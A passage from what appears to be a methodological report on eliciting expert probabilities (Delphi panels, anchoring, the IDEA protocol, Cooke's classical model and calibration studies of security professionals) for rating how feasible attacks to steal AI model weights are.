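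| Both steps together | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion changed many answers but improved hardly more than it spoiled. Dalkey had even warned the groups about the usual problems with meetings.

A study by Campbell, which Dalkey also describes, is closer to real forecasting. Graduate students, some with business experience, predicted 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups meet and agree on some of the answers, which made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine.

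One explanation is that the Delphi groups had less left to gain. Dalkey found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, any change was likely to be for the worse. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft ended with workshops, and Dalkey's finding suggests that discussion there is most useful for attacks that the panel initially understood badly. Discussion could easily make a correct rating worse, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which ratings are correct.

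Some results are less favourable to Delphi questionnaires. Sackman cites a 1970 study by Farquhar in which Delphi groups did much worse than face-to-face groups at estimating how much labour a software project would need. Estimating a software project, like judging whether a gang could get into a server room, involves many linked details that people may need to talk through. This is much less true of guessing the number of telephones in Africa. Sackman also argues that Campbell's Delphi forecasts were not much better than extending the recent trend of each index.

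### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

When people see each other's answers, their answers converge more than they improve. Across Dalkey's experiments, the group's median improved on 89 questions after the first feedback, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Improvements made up 64 percent of the changes, which is better than chance, but the gain in accuracy was small compared with the fall in the spread of answers.

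The improvement seems to have come from participants who kept their first answer, who were more accurate, on average, than those who changed theirs. When the others moved towards the middle of the group, they also moved towards these participants, which brought the group's average closer to the truth. Dalkey found that people also moved somewhat further if their first answer was further from the truth, but the median had a much stronger effect.

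In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Switzerland for accurate estimates of geographical facts and crime statistics. Each student estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, some students saw nobody else's answers, while others saw either the group's average or everyone's answers. Seeing others' answers narrowed the spread of estimates and made people more confident, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

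In one set of results feedback helps a little and in the other it doesn't help at all, but in both it reduces disagreement more than it reduces error. The final spread of answers is therefore a misleading measure of uncertainty. For example, ten experts might first put an attack's chance of success at between 5 and 60 percent, with a median of 20. After they see the median, their answers might run from 15 to 30 percent, with the median still at 20. If the true chance is 45 percent, only the first range contains it, and a company that saw only the second would think the panel had ruled out a chance that high.

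In Dalkey's data, the average error of a group's first answer rose in proportion to the spread of its members' answers. The correlation for individual questions was only 0.26, so a wide spread on one attack doesn't show that its rating is wrong. Across the 38 rows of RAND's table, though, those with the widest first-round spread would probably contain the largest errors. An analyst should therefore publish the first-round spread next to the final rating.

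Even the first-round spread may be too narrow, because a single number doesn't show how unsure each person is. In two of his experiments, Dalkey asked students for low, middle and high estimates, then combined everyone's ranges. The combined distribution was on average three times as wide as the distribution of single estimates in his other experiments. On that evidence, five experts who all rate an attack 3 could each think it might be a 1 or a 5.

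### Anchors

In an anchoring experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then had the participant estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel showed 10 and 45 percent when it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

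A rough measure of the anchoring effect is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, here 20/55, or about 36 percent.

Anchoring affects professionals too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents visit a house and gave them information packets with different asking prices. Agents who saw higher asking prices gave higher valuations. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the gap between valuations was 41 percent of the gap between asking prices for the agents, and 48 percent for business students with no experience of property. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents insisted that it hadn't. Warning experts about anchoring, or asking them afterwards whether it affected them, is therefore unlikely to protect much against it.

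The experts who received RAND's tentative scores in 2024 were in a similar position to the estate agents. An asking price contains some information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, and so does a draft rating based on other experts' opinions. Someone who knows little about wiretaps should move towards the draft rating. But people can't easily judge how far to move, and an analyst who sees only their final answers can't tell how much the draft influenced them.

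A draft score that pulled the experts' average about 40 percent of the way towards it would decide many ratings. Suppose that, without seeing a draft score, the experts would give an attack 1.2 on average, which rounds to 1. If they first see a draft score of 2, their average becomes 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.52, which rounds to 2. If they would have averaged 1.8 but first see a draft score of 1, their average becomes 1.48, which rounds to 1. Since RAND's rule requires a defence only for ratings above 1, in both cases the person who wrote the draft would have decided whether the company needs one.

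The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to collect each expert's own score before showing them any others, as RAND did with the worksheets for its 2026 study. If a draft table already exists, the analyst can send it to a random half of the panel and a blank table to the other half. The difference between the two halves' scores measures the draft's influence. With 32 experts who each comment on a minority of rows, this comparison would be too noisy for any one attack but might work for the table as a whole.

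A vivid example can also act as an anchor, so a famous breach in the briefing material might raise the scores for attacks that resemble it.

### What anonymity buys and what it costs

Dalkey gives three reasons for keeping people apart. The person who talks most has a lot of influence on a group but doesn't necessarily know more, much of the talk serves the speakers' interests instead of the problem, and people adjust their judgments to fit in with the majority. Anonymous answers mostly help with the influence of the most talkative person and the pressure to conform. A junior penetration tester can contradict a former intelligence chief without anyone knowing who did, and the chief can change an answer without losing face.

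It is unclear how much of Delphi's advantage comes from anonymity. In the experiment with ten students, the questionnaire groups worked in separate cubicles, saw medians and quartiles, and never had to agree. The discussion groups talked and had to reach a consensus if they could. Any of these differences could explain the 13 to 7 result. To isolate anonymity, researchers would have to run the same questionnaire twice, once with names on the answers and once without.

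Sackman thought anonymity did more harm than good, because panellists never have to answer for their numbers and can blame unnamed colleagues for any result they dislike, while the organisers can say they only reported the experts' opinion. He also thought it prevented real argument, because organisers summarise and soften the reasons before anyone else sees them. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its value.

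That recommendation looks too harsh in light of Rowe and Wright's review, but the point about accountability still applies to ratings of weight theft, because anonymity would protect someone who skews a score for commercial reasons just as much as someone who contradicts a superior.

An analyst can get most of the benefit of anonymity with fewer drawbacks by hiding the experts' names from the panel but still knowing them. Each expert could also have a code name that stays the same in every row. The others could then write to "Expert 7" and ask why bribery deserves a 5, and they could notice if Expert 7 gives high scores only to attacks that one type of product stops. As with RAND's 2026 panel, this wouldn't hide the identity of the panel's only specialist in a field.

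### Asking only the dissenters for reasons

Delphi organisers have often asked for explanations only from people with unusual answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting those whose estimates fall outside the middle half of the group to defend or reconsider them. This saves time and can uncover knowledge that only one person has.

Asking only outliers to explain their estimates makes disagreement more work than agreement. Sackman complains that organisers ask very little of the people in the middle. A busy expert can avoid writing a paragraph by moving a little closer to the median, so the panel will converge partly because some members are tired. The request for corrections in RAND's 2024 study created a similar imbalance.

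If only experts with outlying answers have to explain them, nobody learns why the others chose theirs. An expert may rate an attack 3 after investigating several cases, or because 3 is the middle of the scale. An analyst could ask for reasons from everyone outside the middle half of the answers and from a few randomly chosen experts inside it. A "don't know" option would let experts who would otherwise guess decline to answer.

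Circulating the reasons may not improve the answers, however. When Dalkey passed on dissenters' written reasons, the groups were no more accurate than those that saw only the numbers. In the experiment with ten students, the questionnaire answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that, although the later rounds included reasons. But students guessing at almanac facts have few useful reasons to share. A specialist who writes "I have investigated four attempts of this kind, and three succeeded" gives the others information that a median doesn't convey.

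### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is meant to keep the benefits of both private answers and open discussion. Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately. They then see everybody's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, without having to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst aggregates these mathematically. The main difference from RAND's 2024 procedure is at the end, where no draft score has to withstand group discussion.

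For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step question. Applied to bribery, it might read:

> Imagine 100 criminal gangs, each trying to bribe an employee at a different technology company. Realistically, what is the lowest number of gangs that would succeed? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first is meant to make people think about both ends before they settle on a best guess. The fourth step replaces the usual instruction to give a range with, say, an 80 percent chance of containing the truth. People are bad at producing a range to fit a given percentage, and somewhat better at judging a range they have already produced.

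Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-question format on 79 specialists in public health and ecology. After adjustment to 80 percent confidence, their ranges contained the true value about 68 percent of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than with the usual three-question format.

To make such an adjustment, an analyst who wants 90 percent ranges divides 90 by the expert's stated confidence and multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by the result. If an expert gives a low of 10, a high of 40 and a best guess of 25 with 60 percent confidence, the multiplier is 90/60, or 1.5. The range becomes 2.5 to 47.5, so the attack could belong anywhere from 1 to 3 on RAND's scale. An expert who gave the same three numbers with 90 percent confidence would keep the range of 10 to 40.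 The multiplication is only a convention, since a person's uncertainty may not widen so evenly.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested the whole procedure. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which predicted 14 measurable outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. A group's pooled estimates almost always performed better than those of its individual members, and the discussion and second round improved the estimates further. The study had no comparison group that used plain Delphi or an ordinary meeting, so it can't show that IDEA is better than either.

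Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI models help cyber attackers. They ask for a best guess and a confidence interval for each step of an attack, because they consider a single number too precise for something so uncertain.

The most important part of the protocol is the private estimate after the discussion. RAND could adopt it with little extra work by asking for it only in cells whose average is close to the 20 percent boundary. If all the scores in a cell move towards one participant's opinion, the analyst should find out whether that person presented evidence or was merely persuasive.

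### From students to cleared specialists

Most of this evidence comes from people who had no inside knowledge, no secrets to protect and no career at stake. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) describes a RAND experiment designed to test whether results from almanac questions also apply when nobody yet knows the answer. But short-range predictions can soon be checked against events, unlike most ratings of how feasible it is to steal model weights.

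Anchoring probably carries over best, because researchers have found it in professionals doing their normal work. The narrowing of opinions should carry over fairly well too, since it also appeared in the 1951 panel of specialists. Cleared officials who know something the others don't might resist this narrowing more than students do.

The comparison between Delphi and meetings is much harder to apply, because expert panels differ from the student groups in two ways, one favoring Delphi and the other favoring meetings. Students of similar age have little rank to defer to, and nobody remembers their mistakes. Anonymity should help more in a room with a former agency director and that director's former subordinates than it did in the laboratory. But discussion should also help experts more, because specialists in wiretaps, bribery and machine learning software know very different things, while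 students have little to teach each other about telephones in Africa.

Unequal knowledge could also prevent the process that improved Dalkey's results. A lone insider who has seen an attack succeed can keep the same estimate in every round, but the uninformed majority already agrees with the median and has no reason to change its estimates.

Sackman argued that the opinions of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable. If that were true of judgments about cyber attacks, the student experiments would apply well, but there would be little point in consulting specialists. The claim is probably false for attacks that only insiders have seen. For other attacks, whether it holds depends on how good security professionals' estimates are before a group changes them.

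## Tests of how accurate cybersecurity professionals' probabilities are

To test how accurate an expert's probabilities are, an analyst needs questions whose answers the expert doesn't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, calls these seed questions and built his *classical model* around them. Since the late 1980s, analysts have applied the model to volcanoes, public health, aircraft and investment banking. Neither RAND study reports a test of this kind, so the evidence on security professionals comes from smaller studies.

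### Scoring an expert against known answers

The expert gives three numbers for each seed question. The true value should have a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. For example, an expert asked what percentage of a firm's staff fell for a test email might answer 20, 30 and 40.

The three numbers divide the scale into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5 percent of the true values will fall in the bottom band, 45 percent in each middle band and 5 percent in the top one. The *calibration score* is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose probabilities are right would by chance get a result at least as far from these percentages as the actual one.

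Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give an example that uses only the outer limits of an expert's ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten questions should fall outside the range. Three or more will fall outside about 7 percent of the time, four or more about 1 percent, and five or more about 0.2 percent.

The full score uses all four bands. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula as

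T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bands. Suppose that on ten questions three true values fall below the expert's range, three fall above it, and two fall in each middle band. Then

T = 20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] ≈ 15.0

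The analyst looks this value up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bands. The p-value is about 0.002, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly about two times in a thousand. The next table compares this expert with three others who also answered ten questions.

| True values in the four bands, from bottom to top | T | Calibration score |
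|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the third row is overconfident, because their ranges are much too narrow. The expert in the last row gives ranges that always contain the true answer, but their middle number is always too high, which hurts the score just as much. The expert in the second row may have given very wide ranges, but ten questions are too few to show it.

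The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible scale, so very wide ranges score low. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer 20, 30 and 40 scores about 1.16, while 10, 30 and 60 scores about 0.41.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. Suppose the overconfident expert always gives ranges like the first, and the expert with the 1, 4, 4, 1 pattern gives ranges like the second. Their weights are about 0.002 and 0.34, so the better-calibrated expert gets about 160 times the weight. Gaps this large are typical. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

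Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst scores the weighted panel on the same seed questions, as if it were one more expert, and picks the cut-off that gives the panel the best combined score.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, such as the size of that year's fish catch, whose answers official reports later revealed. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight when their estimates were combined. The panel scored 0.93 with these weights and 0.04 with equal ones, although the middle estimates of the damage were similar.

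This panel was not unusually bad. Colson and Cooke looked at 320 experts in 33 professionally commissioned studies, all established specialists in the subjects they were asked about. Of these, 233 had a calibration score of 0.05 or less, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Some low scores may be partly due to the choice of questions. The p-value calculation treats seed questions as independent, but all the experts face the same true values, and one unexpected event can move many of those values at once. If an analyst took ten questions from a single year's report on data breaches, and a new criminal gang made that year far worse than anyone expected, even excellent forecasters would look overconfident. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts were rejected on the usual score, when only 5 percent should have been. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that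 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the example above were equivalent to only about seven independent ones, the overconfident expert's score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.015, which is still poor but high enough for the expert to count under a cut-off of 0.01.

### The dispute over performance weights

In 32 of the 33 studies, a panel weighted by the experts' scores did better than one that weighted every expert equally. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to early comparisons of this kind because Cooke's team judged the weights by Cooke's own formula, on the same questions that had produced the weights, which favors the weighted panel.

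Cross-validation computes the weights from some seed questions and tests them on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews these tests. Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

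Cooke replied that testing by leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, so the panel's probability of heads is 50 percent. Leaving out one tail gives the remaining record an extra head, so under a simple weighting rule the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The panel's probability of tails then drops to 32 percent, and the panel is tested on the tail that was left out. Leaving out a head likewise lowers its probability of heads to 32 percent.

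Colson and Cooke instead computed the weights from 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 percent, for every possible split. Scored by calibration multiplied by information, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. On the unseen questions, the performance-weighted panel's calibration score was about three quarters of the equal-weight panel's and its information score was about double, meaning its ranges were narrower but somewhat less reliable.

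That is not clearly an improvement for a company that wants to know whether an attack's chance of success might be above 20 percent. With a wide range that includes 25 percent, the company would at least know that it might be.

Better evidence for the weights comes from the median estimates, because Cooke's formula doesn't directly reward their accuracy. Eggstaff and colleagues analyzed 62 studies and found that the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74 percent of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so 75 million overstates the amount of evidence, but the percentage is still informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared both kinds of panel with a plain average of the experts' medians. The performance-weighted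 panel's median improved on that average by 65 percent, and the equally weighted panel's median improved on it by 46 percent. So most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them, which an analyst can do without seed questions.

Researchers still disagree about whether to weight experts by their performance. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recounts Bolger and Rowe's point that performance weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke invented the Classical Method and co-wrote much of the evidence for it, though the data are public and others have reanalysed them.

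In 15 of the 33 studies, the version of the model that gives each expert one fixed weight assigned all the weight to a single person. That may be fine for a panel on a narrow subject, such as one species of fish, but RAND's feasibility matrix covers bribery, wiretaps and machine learning software. Its 190 ratings shouldn't all come from whoever did best on ten questions about another subject. Analysts would need separate seed questions and weights for each field.

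### What security professionals predicted, and what happened

Much of the testing of security professionals comes from one group at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. The group concentrated on remote code execution, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run a program on somebody else's machine. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, asked specialists about 24 scenarios with different defences and combined their answers using the classical model. Expected success rates ran from 15 to 67 percent for attacks on servers and from 43 to 67 percent for attacks on users' own programs. On RAND's scale, those estimates would range from 1 to 4, depending on the defences. Because the estimates were used in place of data, they can't show whether the specialists were right.

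Holm, Sommestad and colleagues had a chance to check experts' estimates at an international cyber defence exercise, where sixteen attackers tried to break into the networks of six defending teams. The networks ran on virtual machines that imitated critical infrastructure. Before the exercise, for *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2011), they asked participants to imagine attacking one of the networks and to estimate their chance of success in eight situations. Fifteen people completed the survey. The table pairs the situations that differed only in one memory protection, which the experts thought hardly mattered.

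| Situation | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker is a legitimate user, serious flaw | 81–86% | 8–15 points | 3.5–3.6 |
| Attacker is a legitimate user, moderate flaw | 66–75% | 12–14 points | 3.2–3.4 |
| Attacker is an outsider, serious flaw | 52–55% | 25–30 points | 3.1–3.3 |
| Attacker is an outsider, moderate flaw | 43–44% | 22–29 points | 3.1–3.3 |

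The experts disagreed roughly two to three times as much about outsiders as about legitimate users, yet they felt almost equally sure about both. This suggests that some situations were harder to judge than others, and that asking experts how sure they are reveals little. Holm and colleagues instead conclude from the flat confidence ratings that no situation was harder to judge than another. Several participants said afterwards that they would have preferred to give a probability distribution rather than a single number.

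Holm, Sommestad and colleagues then compared the estimates with the attacks that the participants carried out. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* reports that the experts were generally "fairly inaccurate" at this level of abstraction, although weighting them by expertise would probably produce a better model. This was a single exercise with 15 respondents, one of whom claimed no expertise in security. The respondents did have the advantage of having already seen the network, whereas the people who rated RAND's 38 attacks had to imagine an average company.

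Experts might still be better than the alternatives. Many researchers instead convert the standard severity score for software flaws into a probability of attack. *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) cites an earlier analysis of 34 break-ins during a cyber defence exercise, which found no strong relationship between measures based on that score and how long each break-in took.

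### Eight successes in 1,223 attempts

A later experiment seems at first sight to show that the experts' estimates were far too high. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) ran ready-made attack tools against 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, a closed network built for such tests. Eight of the 1,223 attempts succeeded, or about 0.7 percent. The lowest expert estimate for attacks on servers had been 15 percent.

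The two figures measure different things, for several reasons:

- **The attacker.** Holm and Sommestad imitated a novice who can't adapt a tool to its target. In the exercise survey, security professionals imagined doing the attack themselves, with an exploit that matched a flaw on the machine.
- **The target.** An automated scanner chose which attacks to try. Scanners also report flaws that aren't there, and no skill would make those attempts succeed.
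- **The unit.** The experiment counted attempts, at about six per machine. If the eight successes were all on different machines, the novice got into 4 percent of them, which is still low but six times the rate per attempt.
- **The choice of tool.** All eight successes came from the same tool. A professional would start with the tool that works, while the average includes all those that don't.

In a larger follow-up, Holm and Rodhe tested 194 tools, mostly on default settings, and 185 of 5,839 attempts succeeded, or 3.2 percent. Only 37 of the tools ever worked, but the most reliable of those tested at least ten times worked in 75 percent of its attempts. When a tool had several settings for different versions of a program and couldn't choose the right one automatically, the researchers tried each, so many attempts were bound to fail.

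An expert's estimate of 50 percent and an experimental result of 1 percent could therefore both be right. The experiments do show that a listed flaw is much less dangerous in an untrained person's hands than its severity score suggests, which supports low ratings for amateurs. That may not last, because these imaginary novices lacked the skill to adapt a tool to its target, and an amateur in 2026 can get help with that from an AI model.

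### Recognising a good judge without testing them

Analysts who can't test experts usually judge them by experience, reputation or self-rated expertise. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), part of the Swedish research, tested such indicators in four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity, with 271 participants in all. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration, although participants who rated their own expertise higher tended to have more experience.

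Agreement with the other experts was a better sign of good calibration, with an average correlation of 0.41. It is useful but weak, accounting for only about a sixth of the variation in calibration. It is also likely to fail for secret attacks, such as wiretaps by foreign states, because the one expert who disagrees may be the only one who has seen a case.

Recommendations from colleagues are no better at identifying accurate experts. Colson and Cooke report a review of six panels from other fields in which experts' rankings of one another followed years of experience and publications but not actual performance. RAND found some of its experts through recommendations and let them choose which attacks to comment on, so it relied on peer opinion and self-assessment. Those are reasonable ways to find people who know about an attack, but they don't identify who can turn that knowledge into an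 accurate probability.

Professionals who know a lot about cybersecurity may still give poor probabilities because of how they judge likelihood. Hagenaars (2019) interviewed 15 professionals who carry out risk assessments for organisations, in *An empirical study into how cyber security professionals deal with uncertainty*. When they judged how likely something was, they drew on large incidents they remembered and on how closely a case resembled a typical example. They also stayed close to any figures they were given, including those from outside parties. Some said the final decision wasn't theirs. Hagenaars didn't measure whether the resulting estimates were accurate, but these habits could give a famous breach more weight than many ordinary ones.

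*Developing a common threat scoring system for cyber risk assessment* (2025), a thesis from the University of Twente, describes a scoring formula meant to build in better habits, based on the literature and practitioners' advice. Checks that included public breach reports suggested that it was inaccurate too, rating state attackers too high and criminals and insiders too low. The thesis proposes starting from how common each kind of attacker is, which seems right for an ordinary company. However, breach reports miss most state operations, so the formula may have overrated state attackers by less than the checks suggested.

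### Calibration training

Practice with quick feedback might teach people to give good probabilities even if experience doesn't. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend such training for security staff in their book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. Trainees answer a set of questions with ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the true values, learn how many of the ranges did, and try again.

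One exercise is to imagine a choice between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if the true value is inside the person's 90 percent range, and the second pays if a dial stops in a winning area that covers 90 percent of it. Someone who prefers the dial is less than 90 percent confident in the range and should widen it until the two bets look equally good, while someone who prefers the range should narrow it. Another exercise is to assume that the answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

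Such training should stop people from saying "90 percent" when they mean "fairly sure", but it can't teach them about the subject they are judging. A trained expert who knows nothing about wiretaps should give a range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, which is honest but won't help a company choose its defences. Trainers often use general-knowledge questions because the answers are easy to look up. Colson and Cooke warn that specialists do no better than other people on these questions, and that scores on them don't predict how well a specialist will judge questions in their own field. By contrast, when teachers at a technical college and their students answered technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information. An analyst who trains a panel should therefore test it afterwards on security questions that weren't part of the training.

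*Experts as a service* (2026), a session at an Australian cybersecurity conference, proposes giving experts ongoing feedback through a platform where penetration testers, threat analysts and engineers forecast things like the downtime a company would suffer from ransomware. Forecasters who have been more accurate get more influence. This could work well for events that happen often. For weight theft by a state, the first result might take years, and the platform's operators might not learn of it.

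### Seed questions for theft by a state

According to Colson and Cooke, a good seed question comes from the expert's own field, is closely related to the real question, and has an answer that the expert can't easily look up. Forthcoming reports and unpublished data are typical sources. For state-level theft, no single source meets all these conditions:

| Source | What a good score would show | Main weakness |
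|---|---|---|
| Attacks run in a cyber range after the experts have answered | Good judgment about technical attacks | Nobody to bribe and no building to enter |
| Unpublished results of red-team exercises at real companies | Good judgment about attackers up to about OC3 | Testers work under rules that forbid much of what a state would do |
| Next year's public threat reports | Knowledge of the attacks that defenders detect | Says little about attacks that nobody notices |
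| Newly declassified operations | Some judgment about states | Few cases, mostly old, and the agency chooses which to release |
| Classified records of a government's own operations | Judgment about what top states can do | Only cleared experts can take part, and outsiders can't check the questions |

The questions also have to be about quantities, because the classical model requires a range. A single theft either succeeds or fails, so an analyst should ask about groups of attempts, such as "Of the next 20 red-team exercises at technology companies, in how many will the testers reach the system that holds the company's most valuable data?" The expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which the analyst can score when the exercises end.

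Public reports are the easiest source of test questions and probably the most misleading. A forecaster who knows how security firms work can accurately predict how many state intrusions those firms will announce next year. An official who knows about many undetected operations has no advantage on that question and might do worse. Weighting the OC5 column by such scores could therefore reduce the influence of the people RAND most needed to hear from.

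Only the classified source tests the right-hand side of the matrix directly. Intelligence agencies already have forecasts by their own analysts that they can score, and a government with its own hacking units knows how often its operations reached their targets. A cleared analyst could use those records to write about 15 questions for the cleared members of a panel, leaving out operations that any of the experts worked on. The public would learn only the scores. If most of the cleared experts scored below 0.05, a company would know not to treat their ratings of 4 and 5 as precise. If they scored well, outsiders would have the first evidence, beyond the experts' credentials, that these ratings are more than guesses.

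The number of questions needed limits these tests. Ten questions for each of RAND's nine categories would mean ninety per expert before anyone rated an attack. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so an analyst could test each expert in just the two or three categories that expert plans to rate.

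## Delphi studies of cyber attack, with human and simulated panels

Security researchers use the Delphi method mostly to agree on lists of threats, skills or countermeasures. Few of their panels have produced a probability that anyone could later compare with events.

### Lists, rankings and definitions

Nobody seems to have published a systematic review of Delphi studies in cybersecurity. The closest is *The Delphi Method Research Strategy in Studies of Information Systems* (Skinner, Nelson and colleagues, 2015), which reviews 23 years of Delphi studies in the wider field of how organisations use computers. It recommends Delphi as a qualitative method, and most cybersecurity researchers have used it that way.

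In a Delphi study, Campbell asked 20 information security practitioners how companies should counter social engineering. Over three rounds they agreed on three priority problem areas and a set of countermeasures. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends this study as a model, but warns that a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". According to the same review, the most common mistake is to report the consensus as evidence that the countermeasures work.

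For *Ask the Experts* (2020), researchers interviewed 22 privacy and security specialists about what a security label on internet-connected devices should contain, then surveyed them twice. Researchers have also collected definitions, though not always by Delphi. *Defining Cyber Security and Cyber Security Risk within a Multidisciplinary Context* is based on individual interviews, in which researchers looked for common themes.

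Keeping a panel together is hard even when the subject isn't secret. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes two panels that chose the ideas a test for cybersecurity students should cover. They started in 2014 with 33 and 31 members, most of whom sat on both, but within about eight weeks each had shrunk to the roughly 20 who stayed to the end. According to *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (2017), one panel needed five rounds and the other four. The panels settled on five core concepts, all of which involve reasoning about an adversary.

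Some researchers have proposed using Delphi to estimate probabilities. In *A Framework for Cloud Security Risk Management Based on the Business Objectives* (2020), experts estimate the likelihood of each risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and a moderator accepts the result once agreement reaches 85 percent. This rule determines when to stop, but checking whether the estimates were accurate would also require a record of attacks.

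*Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) is the study closest to RAND's question, though it wasn't a Delphi. In it, 39 experts chosen by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, rated 26 security components from 0 to 100 on how hard each would be to get past unnoticed. The ratings aren't probabilities, so observed attacks can't prove them wrong. But the researchers published every expert's anonymised ratings while keeping the attack scenarios confidential, and RAND could have done the same with the individual scores behind its 190 ratings.

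*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. Respondents estimated the chance that a data-destroying worm, a program that spreads by itself, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They estimated it once assuming that AI would not improve any further, and once assuming that a study at the end of 2025 would find that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop exploits of the most powerful kind within three months. Neither assumption came true, because AI models were still weak at developing exploits when the survey began and then improved dramatically in 2026. Events in 2026 therefore cannot show whether either set of estimates was good.

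In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AI would reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. These forecasts can be checked against events, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

### Nine experts and one ransomware gang

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most thorough attempt to get probabilities of cyber attack from a Delphi panel. It studies how much more damage attackers would do with help from AI. Its nine scenarios use RAND's categories of attacker, from an OC1 amateur sending deceptive emails to an OC5 state committing espionage. The human panel worked on one scenario, in which an OC3 gang attacks a small company with ransomware, stealing and locking up its data and demanding payment.

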